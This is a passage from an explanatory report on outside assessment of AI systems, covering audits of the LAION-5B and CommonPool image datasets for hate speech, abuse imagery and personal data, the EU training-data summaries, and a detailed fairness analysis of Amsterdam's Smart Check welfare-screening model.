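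The choice of experts matters too. The authors acknowledge that past teams lacked specialists in human behaviour and interface design. This was a particular handicap in Copenhagen, where the main question was how people responded to an alert. Because members are unpaid, the teams also could not find enough qualified people to review code or test the systems' security by attacking them. The authors compare the teams' role to scientific peer review. The teams give non-binding advice, while separate audits check legal and technical compliance.

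There has been little follow-up, although the skin-lesion team planned to validate a revised design and later a working prototype, and the Copenhagen team promised a final report. Neither 2021 paper could show whether patients or callers were better off, and two years later Vetter and colleagues described getting owners to act on recommendations as an open problem. Without evidence of benefit, the method's strongest result is that it raised questions the developers had not considered and, in one case, led them to reconsider their aim.

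### HUDERIA and other official assessments

Vetter and colleagues expect Z-Inspection to work alongside official assessments. In a pilot with the Dutch government, they combined Z-Inspection with a fundamental rights assessment of the system that monitors heather fields. The rights assessment provided a structured list of legal concerns, and the Z-Inspection team examined the claims and conflicts behind them.

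HUDERIA is a newer official method that partly overlaps with Z-Inspection. It assesses the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024 through its Committee on Artificial Intelligence. In the Council's example, a hiring system turns out to be biased against some groups, and the plan might be to adjust the algorithm or add human oversight. HUDERIA requires regular reassessment as the technology and its setting change, whereas a Z-Inspection includes later checks only when the team and the owner consider them necessary.

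The methodology sets out the process, and a companion model supplies the practical tools. The OECD's catalogue entry *HUDERIA* (2026) reports that the Council approved the model in 2026. Experts had discussed one part of it, context-based risk analysis, in Strasbourg that February, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance*. In this analysis, assessors look for risk factors in a system's intended application as well as in its design and development, so they would ask about the patients or callers a system will serve before they examine how well it works.

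## Outside inspections of the image collections used for training

In both Z-Inspection cases, the assessors relied on the people responsible for the system for information about its training data. When the data are public, outsiders can examine them without anyone's cooperation, even before a model exists. Researchers have done this with two collections of web images. LAION-5B, released in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION, has about 5.8 billion entries, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. DataComp CommonPool, a research collection released in April 2023, has 12.8 billion entries.

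### How web images become a dataset

Both collections start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Software extracts the address of each image and its alt text, the description a website attaches for people who cannot see the image. The alt text becomes the caption.

Nobody checks billions of image-caption pairs by hand, so curators rely on automatic filters. LAION-5B's curators used a model called CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image. According to Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, they kept pairs that scored above a threshold of 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the language. This filter removes mismatched pairs, but it keeps an abusive image if the caption describes it accurately. A second model estimated the probability that each image was "not safe for work" (NSFW), and LAION published the estimates so that users could filter the images themselves.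 CommonPool's curators discarded images and captions that their filters flagged as explicit. They also ran a face detector, and the program for downloading the collection blurs the detected faces unless the user turns this off.

Both collections are tables of links, captions and other details, so each user has to download the images from the original websites. As links stop working, later users get fewer images, so an auditor may be unable to see pictures that a model was trained on two years earlier.

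An auditor chooses which entries to examine, searches them with software, and checks the hits. A random sample lets the auditor estimate how much of a given kind of content the whole collection contains. Searching the most suspicious entries finds more rare cases, but the auditor cannot apply that hit rate to the rest of the collection.

### Hateful captions

*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane and Prabhu, 2021) examined LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image-caption pairs, and found images and captions depicting rape, pornography, racist slurs and malign stereotypes. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared how common hateful captions were in LAION-400M and in the English part of its successor, LAION-5B, which has over 2 billion pairs. The analysis sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger. A language classifier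 gave each caption separate probabilities of being hateful, targeting a particular group and being aggressive.

In the smaller collection, 0.298% of captions scored above 0.5 on at least one measure, compared with 0.344% in the larger one. The difference is too large to be due to sampling error, so an audit of one version is an unreliable guide to the next. Extrapolating from the smaller collection would have predicted at most 7.1 million such captions in the larger one, but sampling the larger one directly gave an estimate of at least 7.9 million.

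Birhane and colleagues conclude that increasing a collection's size makes hateful content worse. But LAION had also lowered the required match between caption and image from 0.3 to 0.28, and may have drawn on poorer parts of the web archive. The paper mentions both explanations, but comparing two collections cannot separate them from the effect of size.

The counts also depend on the classifier. It gave a hate score of 0.90 to a caption claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call a hostile political slogan rather than hate speech. The paper cites research showing that similar classifiers were more likely to label tweets in African-American English as abusive. Deleting everything such software flags could therefore remove the speech of people the filtering is meant to protect.

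LAION's own NSFW filter checks only the image. About 6% of the images it rated unsafe had captions that scored above 0.5 for hate, compared with 0.24% of those it passed. Since it rates only a few percent of images unsafe, most hateful captions get through. Birhane and colleagues found captions about sexual violence against women next to inoffensive pictures, and recommend filtering text and images together.

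### Images of child abuse in LAION-5B

The law prevents ordinary researchers from searching for and viewing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, had to find such images in LAION-5B without seeing any. Thiel, who was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online harm, explained the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

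The team began with the entries that LAION had scored as most likely to be explicit. It submitted their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such material and could reject false matches. The team then searched LAION-5B for entries whose content resembled the confirmed images, and scanned those too. It used a separate classifier to look for abuse images not yet in any database. Finally, the team compared exact fingerprints stored in LAION's table with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

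The search turned up 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The team looked where such images were most likely to be, so these numbers can't be scaled up to the whole collection. About 30% of the links it checked no longer worked. Thiel guessed that the true number could be two to five times what the team found.

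LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023. LAION (2024) reports that it matched its table against fingerprints and links supplied by child-protection organisations and Thiel, and removed the 2,236 matches. It also removed links from a list of 399 that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private information. If these had been the only removals, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to obtain a list of links to illegal images. The repaired collection, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024 in two versions. One leaves out about 65 million entries and the other about 176 million, so the illegal links are hidden among millions of others.

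LAION calls its count of 2,236 matched links an upper bound and says it refutes higher estimates. As LAION points out, many of those links were probably dead. But LAION relied mostly on exact fingerprints, which fail if anyone has changed the image at all, and no list includes abuse images that nobody has reported. The count is therefore an upper bound only for exact matches to the lists LAION received, and the collection may have contained more.

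The two sides also disagree about how the problem should have been handled. LAION complains that it learned of the findings from journalists one day before publication, though Stanford had known for weeks or months. Thiel says the investigation started because an outsider had reported suspicious content and could not get anyone to act. He thinks LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image while building the collection if it had consulted a child-protection organisation.

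### Personal data in CommonPool

CommonPool's datasheet warned that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". To find out how much, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million entries. They used text recognition on the images, then ran software that flags names, card numbers and other personal details. The software often mistook random digits for identity numbers, so they checked hits by hand before counting them. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and a photograph of an unconscious child in hospital, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition.

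For résumés, they searched for words such as "curriculum vitae" and found 3,634 images that could still be downloaded. Removing images that were illegible, fake or not résumés left 805. They looked for each person online and accepted a match only if a public profile or news item agreed with the résumé on at least three details, such as job title and graduation year, which left 168. The sample was a thousandth of the collection, so the whole collection would contain about 168,000 such résumés, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 after allowing for sampling error. The true number is probably higher, because keywords miss some résumés and many people have no public profile.

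Hong and colleagues also tested the face blurring by comparing the curators' face detector with a commercial one from Amazon on 100,000 random images. Only Amazon's detector found a face in 1,445 of the images, and a manual check showed that 854 of these contained real human faces. The rest were drawings or errors. At that rate, the blurring misses faces in 100 to 119 million images across CommonPool. Most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 pixels (about 20 by 20), so the number of recognisable people is much smaller.

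CommonPool was still available when Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025. The website that distributes it offers a tool for finding and removing one's own data, but people would think to use the tool only if they suspected they were in the collection.

### Harm in the data and harm from a model

Some of these wrongs occur whether or not anyone trains a model. Copying an abuse image is illegal and harms the victim again. Anyone who downloads the collection can misuse a passport scan in it.

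The use of résumés is more disputed because their owners may have put them online themselves. A curator could argue that public information is free to use, but Hong and colleagues cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a use of information by whether it fits the setting in which people shared it. Someone who posts a résumé to find work has not agreed to its use in training an image generator. EU data-protection law covers personal data even when they are public, while California and Oregon exempt some public data. Hong and colleagues accept that people in some professions expect their careers to be visible, but some résumés also gave contact details for referees or the birth dates of the applicant's children, who had no say in this.

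LAION has also argued that it is not responsible for images it does not host. One of its members gave this answer to a person who had found their own medical records through LAION-5B. Only the hosting website can take down the original, but a searchable table makes a forgotten image much easier to find, and everyone who downloads the collection gets a new copy.

Inspecting a training collection is not enough to establish how a model behaves. Researchers have extracted more than a thousand training images from image generators, so a model can reproduce what it was trained on. But Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the presence of personal data does not guarantee that a model will leak it. An assessor would have to test a generator to show that it reproduces someone's résumé. Nor can an assessor infer how often a model produces hateful pictures from the share of hateful captions alone, because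 that also depends on what its developers filtered out and how they trained it.

The Stanford report is similarly cautious. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, it says the abuse images probably had some influence on models, but not necessarily a drastic one, since a model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. A generator trained without abuse images might therefore still be able to produce them. Thiel's proposals for future collections go beyond deleting known abuse images and include leaving out either explicit material or pictures of children.

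### Correcting the data after training

Deleting a link from a collection does not change the copies people have already downloaded or the models they have trained. People had downloaded the DataComp collections 2.2 million times by the time of Hong and colleagues' study. A developer can retrain a model from scratch on cleaned data, but Hong and colleagues call deleting one person's data from a model's training set an unresolved technical and legal problem.

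Thiel therefore wanted websites to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless someone had added safety measures. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a major model-hosting site in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). But Thiel estimated that thousands of models were already derived from it, many adapted to produce explicit images.

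The 2021 audit came before LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion, early enough to influence both. LAION says it refined its filters before releasing each collection, but the Stanford findings show the filters were still inadequate. The later audits of LAION's data came after developers had trained popular image generators on it. The curators could have run most of the same searches before release. These searches are left to outsiders partly because, as Birhane and colleagues note, inspecting a collection takes more resources than assembling it, and just downloading the table for the English part of LAION-5B requires 6.2 terabytes of storage.

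All these audits were possible because the collections were open. The auditors had one kind of outside-the-box access, the training data, and did not need a developer's permission. Thiel suspects that closed training sets have similar problems to varying degrees, and warns against treating the scandal as an argument for secrecy. Openness also carries risks. CommonPool's table lists the position of each detected face so that software can blur it, but anyone can use the same positions to extract the faces.

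### The EU's public summaries of training content

Most leading AI developers do not release their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for this summary, which it calls a "common minimal baseline". Providers state roughly how much text, image, audio and video data they used, when they stopped collecting it, and what types of sources it came from. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026.

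The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Ireland, grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the summaries were hard to find and often vague. Many providers said they had used Common Crawl but did not say which version. None of the providers named the websites their own software collected from, although the form calls for them. The section on illegal content in the summary for xAI's Grok did not mention removing child abuse images.

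AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list, later counted 80 summaries and a further 46 models that the group believes should have one. Some of its grades are:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
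| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Image and video models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

The best grades went mostly to small developers and public projects. The grades reflect AIAL's reading of the law, and the AI Office may disagree about which models need a summary. For example, AIAL lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as missing a summary but concedes that the one for GPT-5.6 Luna might cover it if Sol was built from Luna.

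Even a complete summary would reveal far less than an open collection. If a provider named its version of Common Crawl, outsiders could search a sample of it for passports or abuse images, but they would not know which of these images the provider had filtered out. They also could not check whether the summary was true.

The AI Office can demand information that is not public. It sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

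## Amsterdam's welfare screening model in testing, shadow run and live pilot

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Staff assessed its design and tested it on past cases, in a shadow run and in a live pilot. The city later helped journalists check the results. Outsiders can therefore follow Smart Check from its training data to its use on real applicants, which is rarely possible.

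The city had reason to be careful, because in 2019 it emerged that the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents receiving childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned in 2021. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam's officials believed they had learned from such cases. They consulted the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

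### The screening task and the model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass a suspicious one to the city's investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. An investigation can delay payments, and more than half of investigations into applications find no wrongdoing. An undetected error can also hurt the applicant, who has to pay back any overpayment. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the city's aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, more than catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

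Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that were justified. It used 15 recorded facts about the applicant, called features, such as earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and eventually age, and they avoided postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Other features could still reveal it. The number of addresses, for example, might differ between recent migrants and lifelong residents of the city.

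The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns how each feature raises or lowers the score and adds the effects together. Staff could therefore see which facts had raised an applicant's score, but they could not tell from this whether the model made more mistakes with one group than another. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms called the Algorithm Register, describes three human steps after that. One investigator checked whether the application deserved an investigation, a second carried it out, and an employee of the income department made the final decision. Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged.

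### Past investigations as training data

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients to predict whether a case was worth investigating. City staff had made that judgement for the past cases, and the city admitted that it was open to interpretation, so the model could reproduce the staff's habits. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, points out that checking one group more often uncovers more violations in that group and so distorts the picture of it. That can happen even if every finding is correct.

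The past investigations were also a skewed sample. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that analysed the system, found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the ordinary process flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Caseworkers had already set aside most applications that looked unproblematic, so the model learned from few of them.

A threshold that looks strict on the training data can flag far too many people in practice if cases worth investigating are rarer among ordinary applications. Suppose that half of the training cases are worth investigating and that the model's scores are accurate probabilities for that mix. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 56 to 44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of ordinary applications were worth investigating, the starting odds would be 7 to 93 instead of 1 to 1. An application with the same features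 would then have odds of about 0.096 to 1, a probability of about 9%. The 7% is the rate at which caseworkers flagged people, so the true share may differ.

### The welfare recipients' objections

In autumn 2021, the developers presented their plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives that advised the city. After two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop, writing in March 2022 that "such an experiment affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". *Slimme Check* (2024), published by the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, nevertheless credited the council with valuable input.

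Openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor for fraud. It thought that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The developers met part of the first objection by removing age and reducing the number of variables. They could also test whether the model's errors still fell more heavily on some age groups. That test could not answer the second objection. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%, so for every 1,000 applications the city would score about 970 people who had committed no fraud. The model also looked for honest mistakes, so more than 30 of the 1,000 might have deserved a check. Whether finding those cases justifies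 scoring everyone depends on how much weight people give to privacy and to the money saved.

A statistical test also could not show who should have approved the experiment. Members of the elected city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had first planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

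### Four ways to compare errors between groups

The city wanted the model to perform equally well for different groups of people. To check this, an assessor sorts each group's applicants by whether the model flagged them and whether they turned out to be worth investigating, as the table does for the original model. The counts come from percentages that Lighthouse Reports published, scaled to 1,000 applicants per group and rounded.

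| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Worth investigating, not flagged | 243 | 261 |
| Not worth investigating, flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Not worth investigating, not flagged | 226 | 393 |

These counts yield several measures of fairness between groups:

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged ÷ all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
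| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

A model satisfies statistical parity if it flags every group at the same rate. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. That share was higher for Dutch applicants than for others, so by this measure the model treated Dutch applicants worse.

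The false positive share is the product of the first two measures. For non-Dutch applicants, it is 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%. For Dutch applicants, it is 34.58% × 39.60% = 13.69%, which differs from the published figure only through rounding. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be right, but the model flagged non-Dutch applicants 1.53 times as often as Dutch applicants, so a larger share of them faced a needless investigation.

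The false positive rate is the chance that the model will flag someone whose application is in order. It was 44% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants.

To spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, the city chose to equalise the false positive share. It argued that the false discovery rate put too much emphasis on the efficiency of the model's predictions. One argument for the false discovery rate is that if flags are less reliable for one group, investigators who treat all flags alike will intrude on that group with less justification. The false positive rate best matches the complaint of an honest applicant who wants the same chance of being left alone as any other honest applicant.

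### When the measures cannot all be equal

The measures conflict when two groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who really are worth investigating. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share flagged and *d* for the false discovery rate. Then:

False positive share = *s* × *d*

False positive rate = (*s* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *b*)

If two groups have the same *s* and the same *d*, they also have the same false positive share. But if their base rates differ, dividing that share by 1 − *b* gives them different false positive rates. So unless the model flags nobody wrongly, the share flagged, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate cannot all be equal for groups with different base rates. If any two are equal, the third must differ. With the same exception, the false positive share and the false positive rate cannot both be equal for such groups.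 If the base rates are the same, all four measures can be equal.

In the figures for the original model, the base rate is about 59.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 47.0% for Dutch ones. If the city had achieved its goal exactly and wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the false positive rate would have been 37% for non-Dutch applicants (15 ÷ 40.3) and 28% for Dutch ones (15 ÷ 53.0). The model would have met the city's definition of fairness, but honest non-Dutch applicants would have faced a higher risk of being wrongly flagged than honest Dutch ones.

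A change to a model can narrow several gaps together, although it is mathematically impossible to make all the measures equal at once. In this example, the gap in false positive rates falls from 18 percentage points to 9, so both measures improve. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in stating that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

The base rates depend on the judgement of city staff. The false discovery rate was the only measure by which the model treated Dutch applicants worse, at 40% compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants. If staff had wrongly confirmed one in ten of the 354 flags on non-Dutch applicants that they judged justified, the number of wrong flags would rise from 177 to about 212, and the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would also be 40%.

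### The shadow run

In May 2022, the analytics team next ran the trained model on applications submitted between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, as in a hospital's silent trial. The same month, the City of Amsterdam issued *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide to biased models, which warns that such models can spread harmful patterns on a large scale.

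The original model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the model's features had not prevented the bias.

The city also measured the errors of its own caseworkers, which gave it the kind of baseline that Ayling and Chapman found in only one of 16 impact assessments. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, being more likely to wrongly flag women and people with Dutch nationality. Without this comparison, the city might have assumed that its process would be neutral if it rejected the model.

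### Reweighting the training data

The developers knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They used reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse.

Consider an invented set of 100 Western and 100 non-Western cases, in which 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western ones are worth investigating:

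| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |
| Not worth investigating | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |

After reweighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, and nationality no longer helps to predict the label. Features the model had relied on mainly because they were linked to nationality therefore lose some influence. The method removes the original difference between the groups whether it was real or came from biased investigators, and does not show which was the case.

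On past applications, the correction made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, as the developers had hoped. The model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to its entry in the Algorithm Register, it treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports also found that full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, were now at a greater disadvantage. The city could not have found this in its own analysis because it had not compared applicants with and without children.

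Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had informally advised the city, warned officials that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. The city could in principle check any combination it thought of, but each further division leaves fewer people in each group, and soon too few to distinguish bias from chance.

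### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August and the Algorithm Register April to July. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags could now lead to investigations with real consequences.

The bias reversed, and the model became more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Caseworkers had tended to wrongly flag the same groups. The model also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, but the share of investigations that proved justified barely changed.

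The city gives a more favourable account on Openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. If more people are flagged and the same share of flags are wrong, the number of false positives must rise, so the two accounts cannot both be right if they use the same measure. A fair comparison with caseworkers would have required them to screen the same applications. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old screening, making a comparison impossible.

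Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many applications because its threshold was too low, as might be expected when so many of the training cases were worth investigating, and that raising it would have been easy. That is likely, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those of two years earlier. Running the original model on the 2023 applications would be one way to find out. But this would require investigation results for the applications that only the original model flagged, and the city probably had none for most of those.

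### Chance and the cases nobody investigated

The reversal may also be partly due to chance. Lighthouse Reports gives the 22% difference between women and men without a margin of error, and it could be weak or fairly strong evidence depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. For example, if 800 women and 800 men applied and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men (about 98 women and 80 men), chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. If the rates were 24.4% and 20%, the probability would fall to about one in thirty, which most researchers would call statistically significant.

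Making several comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. Lighthouse Reports split the applicants into groups in eight ways, three of them by age. If the eight comparisons were independent and there were no real bias, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. The actual comparisons overlap, so the chance is somewhat lower.

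But a pilot this small could not have ruled out unintended discrimination either. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group of 800, the margin of error on the difference would still be about plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. One group's true risk of being wrongly flagged could therefore be almost a quarter higher than the other's without showing up in the pilot. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city stopped the project because it could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty.

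Statistical significance does not settle whether the city discriminated. *Evaluation*, a chapter from a manual for audit software, treats a significant difference in false positive rates as an indication of discrimination against the disadvantaged group, but Weerts argues that such measures can never replace the legal test. Dutch law allows a neutral-looking practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group if the practice has a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. The city would have struggled to show that Smart Check was necessary, because it did no better than caseworkers in the results that Lighthouse Reports describes.

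The choice of cases to re-investigate also limited what the city could measure. If investigators look only at flagged applications, the city can calculate the share flagged, the false discovery rate and the false positive share. It cannot calculate the false positive rate, the base rates or the number of faulty applications the model missed, because nobody knows how many of the other applications were in order. Lighthouse Reports obtained figures for people the model had not flagged, but counted those people as correctly passed when caseworkers had also seen no need for an investigation. The published false positive rates therefore rely partly on the caseworkers' screening, which the city already knew to be biased.

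Investigating a random sample of unflagged applications would fill this gap. In a live pilot, that would mean investigating people whom neither the model nor a caseworker suspected. A shadow run is a better time to do it because the findings have no consequences for applicants, though investigators would still have to look into their private affairs.

### Testing by journalists with the city's help

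Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for documents, code and data in January 2023. It had fought for more than a year to obtain similar material elsewhere, but the city complied immediately. Officials were confident at the time that they had built a fair system, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. They disclosed the code, extensive documentation and several versions of the model, which gave the journalists white-box access.

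European data-protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests for city officials to run on the real data, and the officials returned only totals. The results covered eight demographic divisions, three sets of data (the training and test cases, the shadow run and the pilot) and the model before and after reweighting. Casper and colleagues had suggested a similar arrangement for companies that want to protect their model weights, whereas Amsterdam could share its model but not its data.

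The arrangement required trust, since the city could have returned false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with internal reports that the city had not written for publication. However, the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original division between training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were substantively the same. The city returned separate totals for each characteristic, so nobody could use them to test de Zwart's concern about migrant women.

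Lighthouse Reports had earlier examined a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. It reported that the model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, fluency in Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. On average, the city selected about 1,000 people a year for investigation from the top of the list. The code included a script to check whether the model singled out certain groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Rotterdam said it had suspended the model after other internal assessments found bias that the city could not remove.

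In Rotterdam, the journalists obtained the model and also its training data, because the city had accidentally left real records in a file of charts. To measure the direct effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. The same test would have found nothing in Amsterdam, where gender was not an input and any bias had to come through other features. The journalists had no accuracy figures for different groups in Rotterdam, so they could show that the model gave some groups higher scores but could not compare how often it wrongly flagged them. Amsterdam's cooperation made this more informative comparison possible, although its model was also more carefully designed.

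### What officials, critics and researchers concluded

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed enormous bias. In April 2024, the city council agreed to end the project. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

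Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted around 12 more months to test and improve the model. A year of applications would have reduced the margin of error by roughly a third to a half. But unless the city returned to a shadow run, it would have had to keep using a possibly discriminatory model on people who needed money quickly. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, later thought it might have been a mistake to start with one of the most complicated systems. He said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

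Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that ending the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whose judgements the city had also found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, and noted that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. These objections are a strong argument against treating the old process as a safe default, but a weaker one for Smart Check, because the journalists' figures show that it put more people under investigation without finding problems at a better rate.

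De Zwart drew the opposite lesson, that the city had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" on a fundamentally bad idea. In early November 2023, he advised the city to stop because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk. The pilot supports the second reason better than the first, since caseworkers can treat people unequally too. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A mistaken flag from such a system might lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

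Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said her group had opposed the pilot partly because it might discriminate, and had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs and the burden of documenting every change in a recipient's life. IJmker thought the city's many procedures had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified, and wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued that such systems work only when people accept them. If she is right, the city had a serious warning in March 2022, two months before the shadow run revealed the original model's bias.

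### After the pilot

The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model can identify applications that deserve investigation better than staff can. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. According to a letter from Gemeente Amsterdam, the city government, the elected council passed a motion in December 2023 calling for further steps if an inquiry found racism in the department responsible for welfare.

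The legal position also became less certain. EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on profiling, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, describes the disagreement that followed in the Netherlands. The government's lawyers concluded that selecting someone for an extra check on the basis of a profile would probably fall under the restriction too. The Dutch data-protection regulator replied that public bodies could use risk profiling without a special law if they met five conditions:

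- They have investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it.
- They check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
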